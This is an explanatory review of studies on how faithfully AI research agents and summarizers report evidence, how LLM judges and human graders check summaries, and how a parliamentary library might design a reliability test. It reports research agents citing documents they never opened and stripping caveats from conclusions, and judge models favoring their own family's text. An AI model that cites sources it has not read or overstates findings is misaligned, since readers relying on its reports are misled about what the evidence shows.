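In "scope expansion", a report drops the conditions under which a result holds, for example by presenting an advantage found in particular comparisons as a general one. In "premature closure", it makes a result sound final with phrases such as "definitively proves" or "the best approach". Smoothing was stronger when the agent was asked which of two approaches was more promising, or for an overview of a whole topic. Asking which approach is more promising implies that one is, and an agent that has to justify its choice tends to leave out the qualifications. Asking under what conditions each approach works better might help, though the study didn't test that.

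### Agents seldom open the pages they cite

One possible cause, judging by the logs of two systems, is that they don't open most of the documents they cite. Luna cited 496 documents in its ResearcherBench reports and opened 95 of them, or 19 percent. In 45 of the 65 reports, it opened none. Sonnet 5 cited 1,458 documents and opened 34, about 2 percent. Luna worked mostly from the excerpts its search tool displays, which had a median length of 585 characters, or roughly 100 words. An excerpt that short can include a paper's main finding but will often leave out its limitations.

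To test this explanation, Singha Roy and colleagues had both models write new reports on 61 of the questions. In one version, the model could not search but received the full text of the documents its first report had cited. In another, it searched as before but had added instructions to calibrate its claims to the evidence. A third version combined the two changes. The table gives the percentage of claims that scored 3 or more.

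| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29 | 61 |
| Web search and calibration instructions | 26 | 44 |
| Full documents only | 23 | 51 |
| Full documents and calibration instructions | 12 | 25 |

For Luna, the instructions alone removed 4 points and the documents alone 6, but together they removed 17. For Sonnet 5, the reductions were 17, 10 and 36 points. In both cases the combined reduction was larger than the sum of the separate ones. This makes sense, because a model can't report a limitation from a page it hasn't opened, and a model that has the page may still leave the limitation out unless someone asks for it. The finding also helps explain why instructions to be accurate have worked in some earlier studies and failed in others, since their effect may depend on which documents the model has.

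A model could also get a low score by hedging every claim until the report has no content. The researchers argue that this didn't happen, because reports written with both changes were 30 to 40 percent longer than the originals and contained only about a tenth fewer conclusions. They also say that the main message of a claim tends to survive, and give an example about how an AI system can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones.

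The original claim in that example was that a system should protect its older knowledge softly and never freeze it permanently. It scored a 4 because the cited papers included successful methods that freeze parts of the system. The new version, which listed both freezing and soft protection as options, scored a 1. It is more faithful to the papers, but it no longer recommends one method over the other. Someone who needs a recommendation may find it less useful, even though the evidence never justified the original one.

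A separate experiment tested whether the evidence collected by the two agents was useful. Luna and Sonnet 5 revised their original reports without searching again, and GPT-5 graded the results against criteria written by experts. With the SmoothScore evidence, Luna's score rose by 4.4 points (from 68.3) and Sonnet 5's by 12.0 (from 64.4). With the full documents, which were five to ten times as long as the extracted evidence, the scores rose by 4.1 and 9.7 points. Revising without new material raised scores by about a point or less. So the evidence contains information that experts want in a report, but the experiment doesn't show that the judge scores claims correctly.

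The number of documents seems to matter less than how a system uses them. Systems that cited more documents tended to smooth more (a correlation of 0.37 across systems and question sets), but within a single system the correlation was only 0.03. Onweller and colleagues found that support for individual sentences fell sharply as models searched more. Both results can be true because a report can cite the wrong pages for its facts without broadening its conclusions.

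### How far to trust the rankings

Smoothing is a matter of degree, so people disagree about it too. Two annotators scored 73 claims using the judge's criteria, without knowing which system had written them. They gave the same score to 58 percent of the claims and came within a point of each other on 96 percent. The judge gave the same score as the first annotator on 56 percent and came within a point on 93 percent, so by this measure it is about as good as a second person.

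The cutoff at 3 is less reliable, because a difference of one point can move a claim across it. Of the claims that the judge flagged with a score of 3 or more, the first annotator scored only 62 percent that high. Multiplying every figure in the results table by 0.62 would not correct for this, because false alarms make up a larger share of the flags when real smoothing is rare.

Suppose the judge flags 95 percent of the claims that a careful person would call smoothed, and also 25 percent of those that the person would accept. A system that smooths 5 percent of its claims and one that smooths 97 percent would get these results:

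0.95 × 5% + 0.25 × 95% = 28.5%

0.95 × 97% + 0.25 × 3% ≈ 93%

These are close to the figures for Luna and Gemini on ResearcherBench. The error rates are invented, but they show that Luna's true share could be far below 29 percent while Gemini's stays near 93 percent. If the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes with every system, its errors shrink the measured gap between the best and the worst. The low figures are therefore the least certain estimates of how often a system smooths.

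The systems at the top and bottom of the ranking should stay there even if some of the judge's flags are wrong. Gemini would draw level with Luna on ResearcherBench only if a person checking the flags rejected about two thirds of those for Gemini and none of those for Luna. That could happen only if the judge were strongly biased against Gemini's style of writing. If the 73 claims came evenly from the seven systems, there were only about ten per system. That is too few to rule out some bias of this kind, but probably enough to notice one so extreme.

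The order within each group is much less reliable. The order of Luna and Sol changes from one question set to another, as does the order of QUEST and DR Tulu. Opus 5.5 beat Sonnet 5 on all four sets, but by only one point on one of them, and the confidence intervals for their average scores overlap on every set. These results are a reasonable basis for preferring Luna or Sol to Gemini Deep Research, but not for choosing between the two Claude models.

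SmoothScore also takes evidence only from the documents a report cites. Gemini cited roughly two to five times as many as Luna or Sol, which gave the skeptic agent more chances to find an objection. The number of citations can't be the whole explanation, because QUEST cited only about ten documents per report and still smoothed more than half of its claims. Using only cited documents also means that an agent could cite three favorable trials, leave out ten unfavorable ones, and get a perfect score for a conclusion that most of the research contradicts.

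## How well models and people check summaries

SmoothScore's judge, like most of the graders that produced the figures so far, had to decide how well a text supports a claim. Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American policy research organization, tested language models on that decision alone in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports*. Three systems judged how truthful each claim about a policy report was according to that report. They picked the right one of six categories for 48 to 54 percent of the claims.

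That range comes from RAND's account. The more detailed figures below come from *The Mirage of Grounded AI*, a post about the report on the blog Pascal's Chatbot Q&As. ChatGPT-5.5 wrote the post, so these figures are themselves from a language model's summary of a policy document. The post matches RAND's account on the overall scores and the number of categories, but its conclusions are broader. Abdurahaman and colleagues wrote that "these baseline configurations might require modification and testing", which became "LLMs are not yet dependable policy analysts" in the post.

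### Six categories of truthfulness

Suppose the town council publishes an evaluation of its high street closure. Air pollution fell by 12 percent, and traffic on nearby Mill Lane rose from 4,000 cars a day to 5,000. Takings rose at cafés but not at clothes shops. The bus company wants the closure to stay, and the traders' association wants it to end. Claims about this evaluation could fall into any of the six categories:

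| Category | Example of a claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly true | Air pollution fell by 12 percent | the evaluation gives this figure |
| True by inference | Traffic on Mill Lane rose by a quarter | it follows from the two traffic counts |
| Partly true | Takings rose at cafés and clothes shops | only the cafés' takings rose |
| Divergent positions | The closure should stay | the evaluation contains views on both sides |
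| Contradicted | Air pollution did not change | it fell |
| Unsupported | The closure reduced accidents | the evaluation doesn't cover accidents |

The test had 240 claims about 14 RAND reports. A system using ordinary retrieval-augmented generation got 48 percent right. GraphRAG, which turns the documents into a network of linked names and facts and then searches it, got 54 percent. A third system, which used a model that can take in very long texts, got 53 percent. With 240 claims, each score has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the order of the three systems could be due to chance.

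When the researchers merged the categories into true and false, the scores rose to between 75 and 80 percent. Part of that rise is arithmetic, because a system that guessed at random would be right a sixth of the time with six equally common categories and half the time with two. Correcting the best score of each kind for guessing, much as Cohen's kappa does, narrows the gap:

Six categories: (0.54 − 0.17) / (1 − 0.17) ≈ 0.45

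Two categories: (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

These figures are rough because the categories were probably not equally common. The systems appear to have been less accurate on the fine distinctions, but far from reliable even on the simple one.

### Why half-right claims are hard

One claim in the test was that several listed signs of stress among teachers had all increased by a statistically significant amount. The expert called it partly true, because the report did not describe the increase in one of them, "difficulty coping", as significant. GraphRAG classified the claim as true. A search for the claim would lead to the right passage, and nearly every word would match. Only the word "all" is wrong, and finding that error requires checking each sign separately.

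No single sentence in the report matches an inferred claim, so a checker has to do arithmetic or combine two passages, and then decide how large a step still counts as inference. A checker can reject an unsupported claim only after looking through the whole report, and a model may accept one such as "the closure reduced accidents" because it sounds likely.

Policy writing produces many such claims. One paragraph of an evaluation can contain a statistically significant result, another that could be due to chance, and an interest group's opinion of both. A sentence summarizing that paragraph can easily be right about one of these and wrong about another.

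It is unclear how well people would do on the same task. Sixteen experts validated the claims, but no second expert graded them independently to measure how often two experts would choose the same category. When two people scored claims for SmoothScore on a five-point scale, they gave the same score only 58 percent of the time. If RAND's experts agreed with each other about as often, 54 percent would be a respectable score.

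Abdurahaman and colleagues also tried having models write the claims, and found that the models struggled to produce complex ones. According to Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, OpenAI's o3 wrote the first drafts, but many were superficial or too easy, and the experts had to revise or replace them. The test was probably still easier than an analyst's real work, because only 17 of the final 240 claims counted as highly difficult and each claim concerned a single report.

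OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, a year before RAND published the results. The researchers recommended trying newer reasoning models, so the systems they tested probably date from 2025 or earlier. Their scores are a poor guide to how the leading models of late 2026 would score.

### Errors in human labels

Tests of automatic checkers usually treat human verdicts as the right answers. But Zhang and colleagues found that people tend to pass a summary when most of it is right, which they call averaging bias. Suppose the source supports the first two sentences of a summary but not the third, so the sentences score 1, 1 and 0. A strict rule takes the lowest score, 0, and fails the summary, but a grader who goes by the average, 0.67, passes it.

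The researchers think this happens because strict checking is tiring. A grader has to compare every detail with a long document, while forming an overall impression takes much less effort. In one example, the summary of a football article put Barcelona six points clear, while the article said the manager was six games away from winning the title. The number six does appear in the article, and the sentence sounds like any other football report. Every annotator gave that summary the top score for consistency.

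In larger-scale tests with five judge models, human verdicts mostly followed the average of each judge model's sentence scores more closely than the lowest score. For the most accurate judge, Qwen3-32B, the correlations on the HaluEval dataset were 0.47 with the average and 0.39 with the lowest score. On another dataset, of news article summaries, they were 0.41 and 0.39.

Inaccurate judges could produce the same pattern. If a judge wrongly flags one sentence in a faithful three-sentence summary, the lowest score falls from 1 to 0 but the average falls only to 0.67, so the average would match the human grades better even if the graders had been strict. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculated how many sentences the judges could get wrong before this became a problem. For the news summaries the limit was 17.5 percent, and the judges' measured error rates were 12 to 16 percent. Zhang and colleagues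 write that the confidence intervals for those rates are also below the limit, but in their table all five intervals extend above it, to between 22 and 26 percent. The judges' errors therefore remain a possible explanation for the pattern in the news summaries.

The average fitted better on HaluEval with all five judges, but this is weak evidence for a different reason. Nobody graded the summaries one by one. HaluEval assumes that the highlights published with CNN and *Daily Mail* articles are faithful, and compares them with false versions written by ChatGPT. Some of those highlights contain links and teasers for other stories, so a wrong label there comes from that assumption rather than from a lenient reader.

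The most convincing evidence comes from two further datasets, in which people labeled single sentences. Zhang and colleagues split each sentence into about five claims. The claims' average score again matched the human labels better than their lowest score, for all five judges on both datasets. All five judges flagged a claim in 14 percent of the sentences that people passed in one dataset and 10 percent in the other. A manual review of 20 such sentences confirmed nine errors. If those 20 are typical, roughly 5 percent of the sentences that people passed contain an error that all five judges could spot. That figure may be too high, because the reviewer was one of the researchers and knew which claim the judges had flagged.

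Several of the confirmed errors would matter in a policy summary:

- A sentence stated that a city will provide a 10.4-acre parcel of land for housing. The source contained only a recommendation to approve the terms.
- A resolution passed "with unanimous support", according to another sentence. The source recorded that "the ayes have it", which establishes a majority.
- A third sentence reported that sales-tax collection had increased by 40 percent. It stood at 40 percent, compared with 32 percent at the same point a year earlier.

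The number of wrong labels varies a lot between datasets. All five judges flagged a sentence in 2 percent of the news summaries that counted as faithful, 7 percent of those in a mixed set that includes research papers and government reports, and 14 percent of those in HaluEval. The figure was 40 percent in a fourth collection, but most of those texts were not summaries, and the software often split them into fragments that nobody could check.

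### What wrong labels do to a detector

Developers rank error detectors by how well they agree with human labels. Suppose 20 of 100 summaries contain an error, and human graders catch the ten obvious errors but miss the ten subtle ones. A lenient detector that flags only the obvious ten would rank above a strict one that flags all 20, because it matches the human labels on every summary.

| Detector | F1 against the real errors | F1 against the human labels |
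|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Lenient | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Under the human labels, the strict detector's ten best catches count as false alarms, so its precision drops to 10 out of 20 and the worse detector ranks higher. Real labels are rarely this bad, and a lenient detector won't miss exactly the errors that people miss, so wrong labels will more often narrow the gap between two detectors than reverse it. But as Zhang and colleagues point out, a detector can top such a ranking by being lenient in the same way as the graders. A model trained on the labels could learn the same leniency.

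### How often judges agree with people

*Sci-Surf* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that recommends new computer science papers and turns each into a blog-style digest. The model DeepSeek-Reasoner compared 1,000 of the digests with the full papers and classified the errors as critical or minor. Digests by Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.22 critical errors each, while those by two Qwen models averaged more than 2.

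Three users then graded 90 digests by the same criteria, 30 each. For overall faithfulness, the judge's verdicts correlated with theirs at 0.61. Cohen's kappa was 0.45. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which the 90.9 percent figure for ReLay's judge did not. The researchers call the judge a "reasonably reliable proxy" for people. In a hypothetical case where the judge and a person each flagged 20 of 100 digests, a kappa of 0.45 would mean that they agreed on about 82 digests but that the person would not flag about 9 of the 20 the judge flagged.

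The judge may have been right in those cases, since the users may have missed errors that it found. Each user graded a separate set of papers, so we don't know how often two users would have agreed. Either way, a judge of this quality is better suited to comparing systems than to approving individual summaries. Random mistakes are unlikely to turn a small difference into a ninefold one, so Gemini's lead over the Qwen models is probably real, unless the judge favored Gemini's writing style.

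That doubt doesn't arise when the same model wrote both sets. Gemini made 0.43 critical errors per digest when working from PDFs and 0.22 when working from cleaner web page text. The conversion problems that made the Stockholm Environment Institute lose so many facts may therefore cause false statements as well as omissions.

### Length, order and family

Some of a judge's mistakes are systematic. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models from 2024 and 2025 choose the better of two summaries of the same article, using 200 science stories from *The Guardian*. Four models wrote the summaries, and some of them may also have been judges.

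The longer summary won 74 percent of the time, though it was only 13 or 14 words longer on average. The researchers then had a program count the words in each summary and send it back for revision until it was close to a tenth of the article's length. This cut the difference to about one word, and the longer summary then won 57 percent of the time. Some of the original advantage may not have been bias, because 14 extra words are enough for another fact.

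The judges then saw each pair in both orders. The order can't change which summary is better, so a judge that chooses a different summary when the order changes must be wrong once. The judges did this with 24 to 53 percent of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. A judge choosing at random would do it half the time. The judges mostly favored whichever summary was next to the article in the prompt.

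Allowing the judges to call a tie made them less consistent in six of eight settings. It worked better when they also analyzed each summary in writing first and judged four qualities separately. Inconsistency was then 44 to 65 percent lower than when they judged the qualities separately without ties or written analysis. But judging the qualities separately had itself made most judges less consistent, so the improvement over a plain question about overall quality was smaller, and in one setting GPT-4o mini was less consistent than with the plain question. The judges also became consistent largely by calling ties. They called a tie in both orders for more than half of the comparisons, and picked the same winner in both orders for only 9 to 29 percent.

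Zarei and colleagues had no human labels to check the judges' verdicts against, so the verdicts could be consistent but wrong. When the test allowed ties, the judges agreed only modestly with one another on individual pairs (kappa was 0.29 to 0.52), although they ranked the four summarizers in a similar order.

A judge may also favor text from related models. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested this with four openly downloadable model families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Models from each family answered 194 general prompts. A judge from each family then compared every pair of answers in both orders, but no judge graded its own output.

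The obvious measure is how much more often the Qwen judge prefers Qwen's answers to everyone else's. By that measure Qwen looks heavily biased, with a gap of 16 percentage points, and Yi not at all. But Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst, so a fair judge would also have preferred Qwen's. The researchers instead took one family's answers at a time and compared the support they got from their own family's judge with the average from the other three judges:

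Qwen's answers: 0.620 − 0.544 = 0.076

Yi's answers: 0.497 − 0.421 = 0.076

The two judges were equally biased. Judges from all four families preferred their own family's answers, by between 3.4 points for Llama and 8.4 for Gemma, and the preference remained after the researchers accounted for human ratings of the answers. Familiarity may be part of the reason. On average, a judge gave each word fragment in its own family's text about twice the probability it gave those in other families' text. Adjusting for this removed 61 percent of the measured effect.

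A bias of this size wouldn't hide a large difference in quality, but it could determine which of two closely matched models ranks higher. In the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a public ranking of chatbots, eight of the nine gaps between adjacent models are smaller than the average preference of 6.7 points.

These models date from 2024, and the prompts were mostly not requests for summaries. The evidence on summaries is mixed. Zarei and colleagues included one model as both writer and judge, and it did not favor its own summaries more than the other judges did. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) found that nine small models preferred their own summaries, and the preference was stronger when those summaries shared fewer phrases with a human-written one. In all of these studies, the judges chose the better of two texts. Taste matters less when a judge checks one claim against one passage, though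 the studies did not measure how much that helps.

### Errors that judges catch and miss

Fox and colleagues compared judges' scores for altered medical notes with their scores for the originals, and found that judges notice false statements much better than missing facts. In practice, a judge sees only one note and has to decide whether to flag it, which is harder.

Among the judges that gave scores, the best flagged 8.3 percent of the notes with an omission and 6.5 percent of the perfect ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Judges that answered yes or no and were told to check for completeness flagged 40 to 42 percent of the notes with an omission. They also flagged 32 percent of the perfect notes, so most of those flags reflected a general tendency to flag notes. These judges answered without reasoning at length first, as a cheap automatic check would. Fox works for Composo,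 which has its own evaluation product, but Composo's judge was also close to chance on omissions.

Omissions were even harder to detect when the missing fact also appeared elsewhere in the note. The best judge scored the damaged note lower 69 percent of the time when the researchers removed every trace of a fact, but 53 percent of the time when a second mention remained. A summary of a policy report could have the same fault if it omitted a cost from its findings but mentioned it in its recommendations.

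LLM judges of radiology reports show a similar weakness. In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026), the judges caught most of the false findings that researchers had planted, but undercounted missing findings whenever a report lacked more than one. Most judges also counted too many errors in reports with fewer than six and too few in reports with more than six. This bias makes good and bad summarizers look more alike than they are.

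Informativeness depends on which facts a summary leaves out, and judges struggle to compare two summaries on it even when neither contains anything false. With both measures that Zarei and colleagues recommend, the judges' verdicts on informativeness still changed with the order of the summaries in 43 percent of comparisons, compared with 15 percent for consistency with the article and 4 percent for fluency.

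Judges can also miss subtle errors in a mostly correct summary. Zhang and colleagues had a person check 25 news summaries sentence by sentence, and 28 percent contained both faithful and unfaithful sentences. The five judges found such a mixture in only 14 percent of the full set. The researchers attribute the difference to small errors that the judges missed.

Having people check summaries instead of models would change which errors get through more than it would reduce their number. Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted patient messages that contained planted errors. The physicians caught omissions and false statements at about the same rate, but only a quarter to a third of each.

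## Planning a reliability test

Suppose the library of a national parliament wants a language model to write two-page summaries of research reports for members. Its researchers write these summaries now. The library has to decide whether to publish the model's summaries as they are, use them as drafts, or leave the work with its staff.

### What readers will do with the summaries

The library should begin by identifying the decisions that depend on a summary. A member might use one to decide how to vote, quote a figure in debate, or choose whether to read the full report. A missing caveat is tolerable when a member is choosing what to read, but not when they are quoting a figure in debate.

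Those uses give the library a way to rank errors by harm. For a summary of the invented exercise trial, the ranking might look like this:

| Grade | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Serious | could change a vote or put a false statement on the record | no mention that the program had no effect on fractures |
| Moderate | needs a correction but leaves the decision the same | a trial of "almost a year" (it lasted six months) |
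| Minor | a reader would lose nothing by it | 421 participants (there were 412) |

An error's grade depends on its consequences, so the same type of error can appear in any row. For example, swapping two digits is a minor error in the number of participants but a serious one in the main result.

Errors that readers are unlikely to notice deserve a higher severity grade. *Safety Evaluation of an Institutional LLM-RAG Deployment* (Dandapani, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) describes such an error in a system that answers questions about World Bank documents. The United Nations International Computing Centre (UNICC) and the Swiss university EPFL evaluated the system before its public release. When asked about climate grants, it credited Madagascar with the US$5.4 million that the bank had approved for Comoros, and Comoros with the US$125 million meant for Mozambique. Both figures appear in the source,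 so a reader who checked only that they were there would have missed the error.

A separate limit for each grade of error works better than a single combined score. The library might require that fewer than 1 percent of summaries contain a serious error, and allow an average of one minor error per summary. If it instead combined the grades, with 10 points for a serious error and 1 for a minor one, a summary with ten minor errors would score the same as one that invents a recommendation. The library should set the limits before anyone sees the model's output, since it's easy to talk oneself into a lower standard afterwards.

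### Choosing reports and preparing the comparison

The test reports should resemble those the library normally works with. Staff can sort last year's requests by type (single studies, program evaluations, audits, literature reviews) and by difficulty. A report is harder if it is long, has mixed results, or includes findings that appear only in tables. Some of the reports should be newer than the model's training data, because that data may include press coverage of older ones.

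If a fifth of the requests are hard, a random sample of 60 will contain only about 12 hard reports, too few to learn much from. The library can take 30 easy and 30 hard ones, as long as it weights the results afterwards. Suppose 3 of the 30 easy summaries and 9 of the 30 hard ones contain a moderate error:

Unweighted rate = 12 / 60 = 20%

Weighted rate = 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%

The 14 percent is the estimate for the library's normal workload.

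Next, staff write a fact checklist for each report from its original pages, before any summary exists, and rate how serious it would be to omit each fact. The library's researchers then summarize the same 60 reports under the same instructions and length limit as the model. Their summaries should go through the usual internal review, because the model would replace that reviewed text. If the library expects staff to edit the model's drafts, it should test the edited drafts as a third version.

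Before grading, someone puts all the summaries into the same layout and removes anything that reveals who wrote them. No grader should get two versions of the same report, or a report that they summarized themselves. Graders look in the summary for each fact on the checklist, then check each claim in the summary against the source. They start from a blank form, because labels filled in by a model would influence their judgment. At the end, they guess who wrote each summary. If they guess much better than chance, the test wasn't blind, and the library should say so when it publishes the result.

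### When no serious errors turn up

Suppose the graders find no serious error in the model's 60 summaries. The true rate could still be well above zero. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a paper about small medical trials, gives the exact upper limit for this situation. If u is the true rate, the chance that n independent summaries all escape is (1 − u)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

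(1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 60: u = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

A shortcut called the rule of three replaces this with 3/n, which gives 5 percent here. So a perfect result on 60 summaries is compatible with a serious error in one summary out of 20. To get the limit down to the library's 1 percent, the test needs about 300 summaries without a serious error:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1, so 299 summaries

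Even a good model can fail that test. If a model made serious errors in 0.5 percent of its summaries, half the permitted rate, it would have only a 22 percent chance of producing 299 summaries without one (0.995²⁹⁹). At 0.1 percent, the chance would be 74 percent. The library could instead allow one serious error, but it would have to choose that rule in advance and test 473 summaries to support the same claim.

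Few libraries can grade 300 summaries in full. It takes less work to grade 60 in full and check another 240, drawn from the normal workload, for serious errors only. If half of the first 60 reports are hard ones, the upper limit on the serious-error rate calculated from all 300 summaries applies to a somewhat harder mix of reports than the library usually handles.

All of this assumes that graders notice every serious error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* discusses the same problem with drug side effects, and advises asking how thoroughly a study looked for them whenever it reports none. If the library's graders catch only 70 percent of the summaries with a serious error, the limit after 60 clean results rises from 4.9 to about 7 percent (4.9 / 0.7).

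### Why 1,000 claims can be worth 345

Claims in the same summary tend to be wrong together, so checking 20 claims in each of 50 summaries gives less information than checking 1,000 claims from separate summaries. A test that checks claim by claim can therefore still have too small a sample.

Survey researchers measure this loss with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies to model testing. It depends on the number of claims per summary, n, and on the correlation between claims in the same summary, ρ. A ρ of 0 means that an error in one claim gives no information about the others, and a ρ of 1 means that a summary's claims are all right or all wrong together. With a ρ of 0.1:

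Design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1) = 1 + 0.1 × 19 = 2.9

Effective number of claims = 1,000 / 2.9 ≈ 345

If 95 percent of the 1,000 claims are supported, the margin of error is about 2.3 percentage points. Treating the claims as independent would give 1.4 points.

The library can also use the formula to decide how to divide its graders' time. Checking 10 claims in each of 100 summaries still takes 1,000 checks, but the design effect falls to 1.9 and the effective number rises to 526. Checking more claims in the same 50 summaries helps much less, because with this ρ the effective number cannot exceed 500, however many claims the graders check.

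Repeated runs need the same correction. Models can give a different summary each time, so the library should run some reports several times to see how much the errors vary, but it can't count those runs as new reports. If it ran 60 reports five times each and the correlation between runs were 0.5, the design effect would be 3, and the 300 summaries would give about as much information as 100 independent ones. If none had a serious error, the upper limit on the serious error rate would be roughly 3 percent, not 1 percent.

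Nobody knows ρ beforehand, but the library can use a cluster bootstrap, which doesn't require an estimate of it. A program draws 60 reports at random from the 60 tested, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the error rate using every claim and run from each report drawn. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95 percent of the results form the confidence interval. *evalci* (2026), a free software package, does this for model tests. The bootstrap is unreliable for a very small test, and also for one without any errors, because redrawing 60 error-free reports always gives an error rate of zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also warns against the usual textbook intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points.

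### Correcting for a checker's mistakes

The library might have an LLM judge check the claims, with people grading only a sample. The judge will miss some unsupported claims and flag some sound ones, so the share it flags won't match the true share of unsupported claims. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978 for imperfect medical tests. The correction requires the judge's sensitivity (the share of unsupported claims it flags) and its specificity (the share of sound claims it passes).

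Suppose the judge flags 12 percent of the claims, with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.95:

Corrected rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.65 ≈ 10.8%

The corrected rate is close to the raw one only because the judge's false alarms and missed errors nearly cancel out. Of every 1,000 claims, about 108 are unsupported, and the judge flags 75 of these and misses 33. It also flags about 45 of the 892 sound claims, so more than a third of its flags are false alarms. This makes the flags unsuitable as a list of corrections.

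When errors are rare, the corrected error rate depends heavily on specificity. If the true specificity were 0.90, the corrected rate for the same 12 percent would be 3.3 percent. If only the sensitivity changed, from 0.7 to 0.6, the corrected rate would be 12.7 percent, a much smaller change.

Both figures have to come from claims that people have labeled, and they bring their own uncertainty. For large samples, Lee and colleagues' formula for the standard error is:

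SE = √[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − r)² × b(1 − b)/m₀ + r² × a(1 − a)/m₁] / (a + b − 1)

Here p is the flag rate, r the corrected rate, a the sensitivity and b the specificity. The judge checked n claims, and people labeled m₀ sound claims and m₁ unsupported ones. With an effective n of 345, m₀ = 150 and m₁ = 50, the standard error is about 3.8 percentage points. The 95 percent interval is roughly 3 to 18 percent, or about 5 to 16 percent if the uncertainty about the judge is ignored.

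*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a comparison of AI and human peer reviews, combines this correction with the cluster bootstrap. The AI classifier had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968 on 164 pairs of review comments that people had labeled as similar or not. Each of 10,000 bootstrap rounds drew a new set of 82 papers and new values for sensitivity and specificity. The formula gives a negative number when the classifier's raw rate is below its false alarm rate of 3.2 percent, so the researchers set the estimate to zero in those cases.

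A judge's error rates may differ from one summarizer to another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is the denominator of the correction formula and equals 0 for a judge that guesses. On biology exam questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on answers by Qwen 2.5 7B and only 0.09 on answers by Gemma 3 12B. Applying one shared correction to both models' biology results produced a confident result in favor of the wrong model. The library therefore needs separate labeled samples of summaries by the old model, the new model and its own staff.

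### Sources with known answers

When testers use real reports, the checklist can be wrong or incomplete. They can avoid this by choosing the facts first and then writing a source that contains them.

Roig (2025) describes RIKER, a test from the company Kamiwaza AI, in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*. A program first fills a database with invented people, companies, dates and amounts. Templates then turn the entries into leases, sales reports and staff evaluations, without using a language model. The documents are consistent with one another, so the agent who closes a lease can also appear in a sales report and an evaluation.

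The questions come from the same database, and a program scores the answers against it. Some ask for a fact from one document, and others require counting or adding across many. A third group asks about people who don't exist or clauses missing from a lease, such as the pet deposit in a lease that never mentions pets. Any specific answer to these questions is made up.

In a larger study, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), Roig tested 35 openly downloadable models, including GLM 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Llama 4. With 32,000 tokens of documents (roughly 24,000 words), the best model invented answers to 1.19 percent of the trick questions, and other leading models did so for 5 to 7 percent. The lowest rate nearly tripled at 128,000 tokens, and every model tested at 200,000 exceeded 10 percent. Part of that rise may be due to which models were tested, because only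 11 were tested at 200,000 tokens and GLM 4.5, one of the best at 32,000, wasn't among them.

A model that is good at finding facts may still invent answers. In the 2025 study, with 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-Next-80B answered 91 percent of the single-document questions correctly but invented answers to 41 percent of the trick questions. Qwen3-Coder-480B answered fewer single-document questions correctly (85 percent) but invented answers to only 7 percent of the trick questions. A library that tested only fact-finding would have picked Qwen3-Next-80B, the wrong model for a job in which invented answers do the most harm.

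The 2025 study also shows how repeated runs can mislead. GLM 4.5 invented nothing at 32,000 tokens in what appear to be 88 answers, but these came from about 11 trick questions asked eight times each. If all 88 answers were independent, the upper limit on the model's rate of invented answers would be 3.3 percent. Treating only the 11 questions as independent raises that limit to 24 percent. With more questions in 2026, the model's rate was between 1.6 and 1.9 percent at temperature 0.

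#### Texts built to cause mistakes

RIKER's leases are plain documents, but the library worries most about mistakes involving caveats and scope. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, a study from the bank BNY, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) had a language model write fictional financial reports of about 500 words, each designed to provoke one of ten errors when another model summarized it. The errors include dropped qualifiers and overgeneralization, as well as swapped names, wrong numbers, lost negations and invented causes.

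Texts meant to provoke dropped qualifiers had to be full of phrases like "subject to regulatory approval", with at least four or five important claims whose meaning changes without the hedge. For instance, a company that "may acquire" a rival becomes one that will acquire it. In texts meant to provoke overgeneralization, every claim had to apply only to a particular region, period or group of clients. Control texts had no traps. Each text came with a list of its facts and a note of what a summarizer would probably get wrong.

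The researchers tested whether software could spot bad summaries without seeing the source. One common method has the model answer ten times and treats disagreement as a warning sign. It did not work here. In 99 percent of the cases with an error, all ten summaries counted as having the same meaning. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the standard version of the method scored about 0.5 for all four models (Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.1 and the older GPT-4.1 mini).

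The 99 percent figure probably overstates how consistent the errors were, because the software grouped summaries by overall similarity, and two summaries that differ in one number are very similar. A finer measure of similarity reached 0.75 for GPT-5.4 but stayed at or below chance for the other three models. Either way, the library can't take agreement between runs as a sign that a summary is right. Pawar and colleagues don't report how often each trap worked, so the library can't learn from their results whether models drop qualifiers more often than they swap names.

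#### What constructed sources leave out

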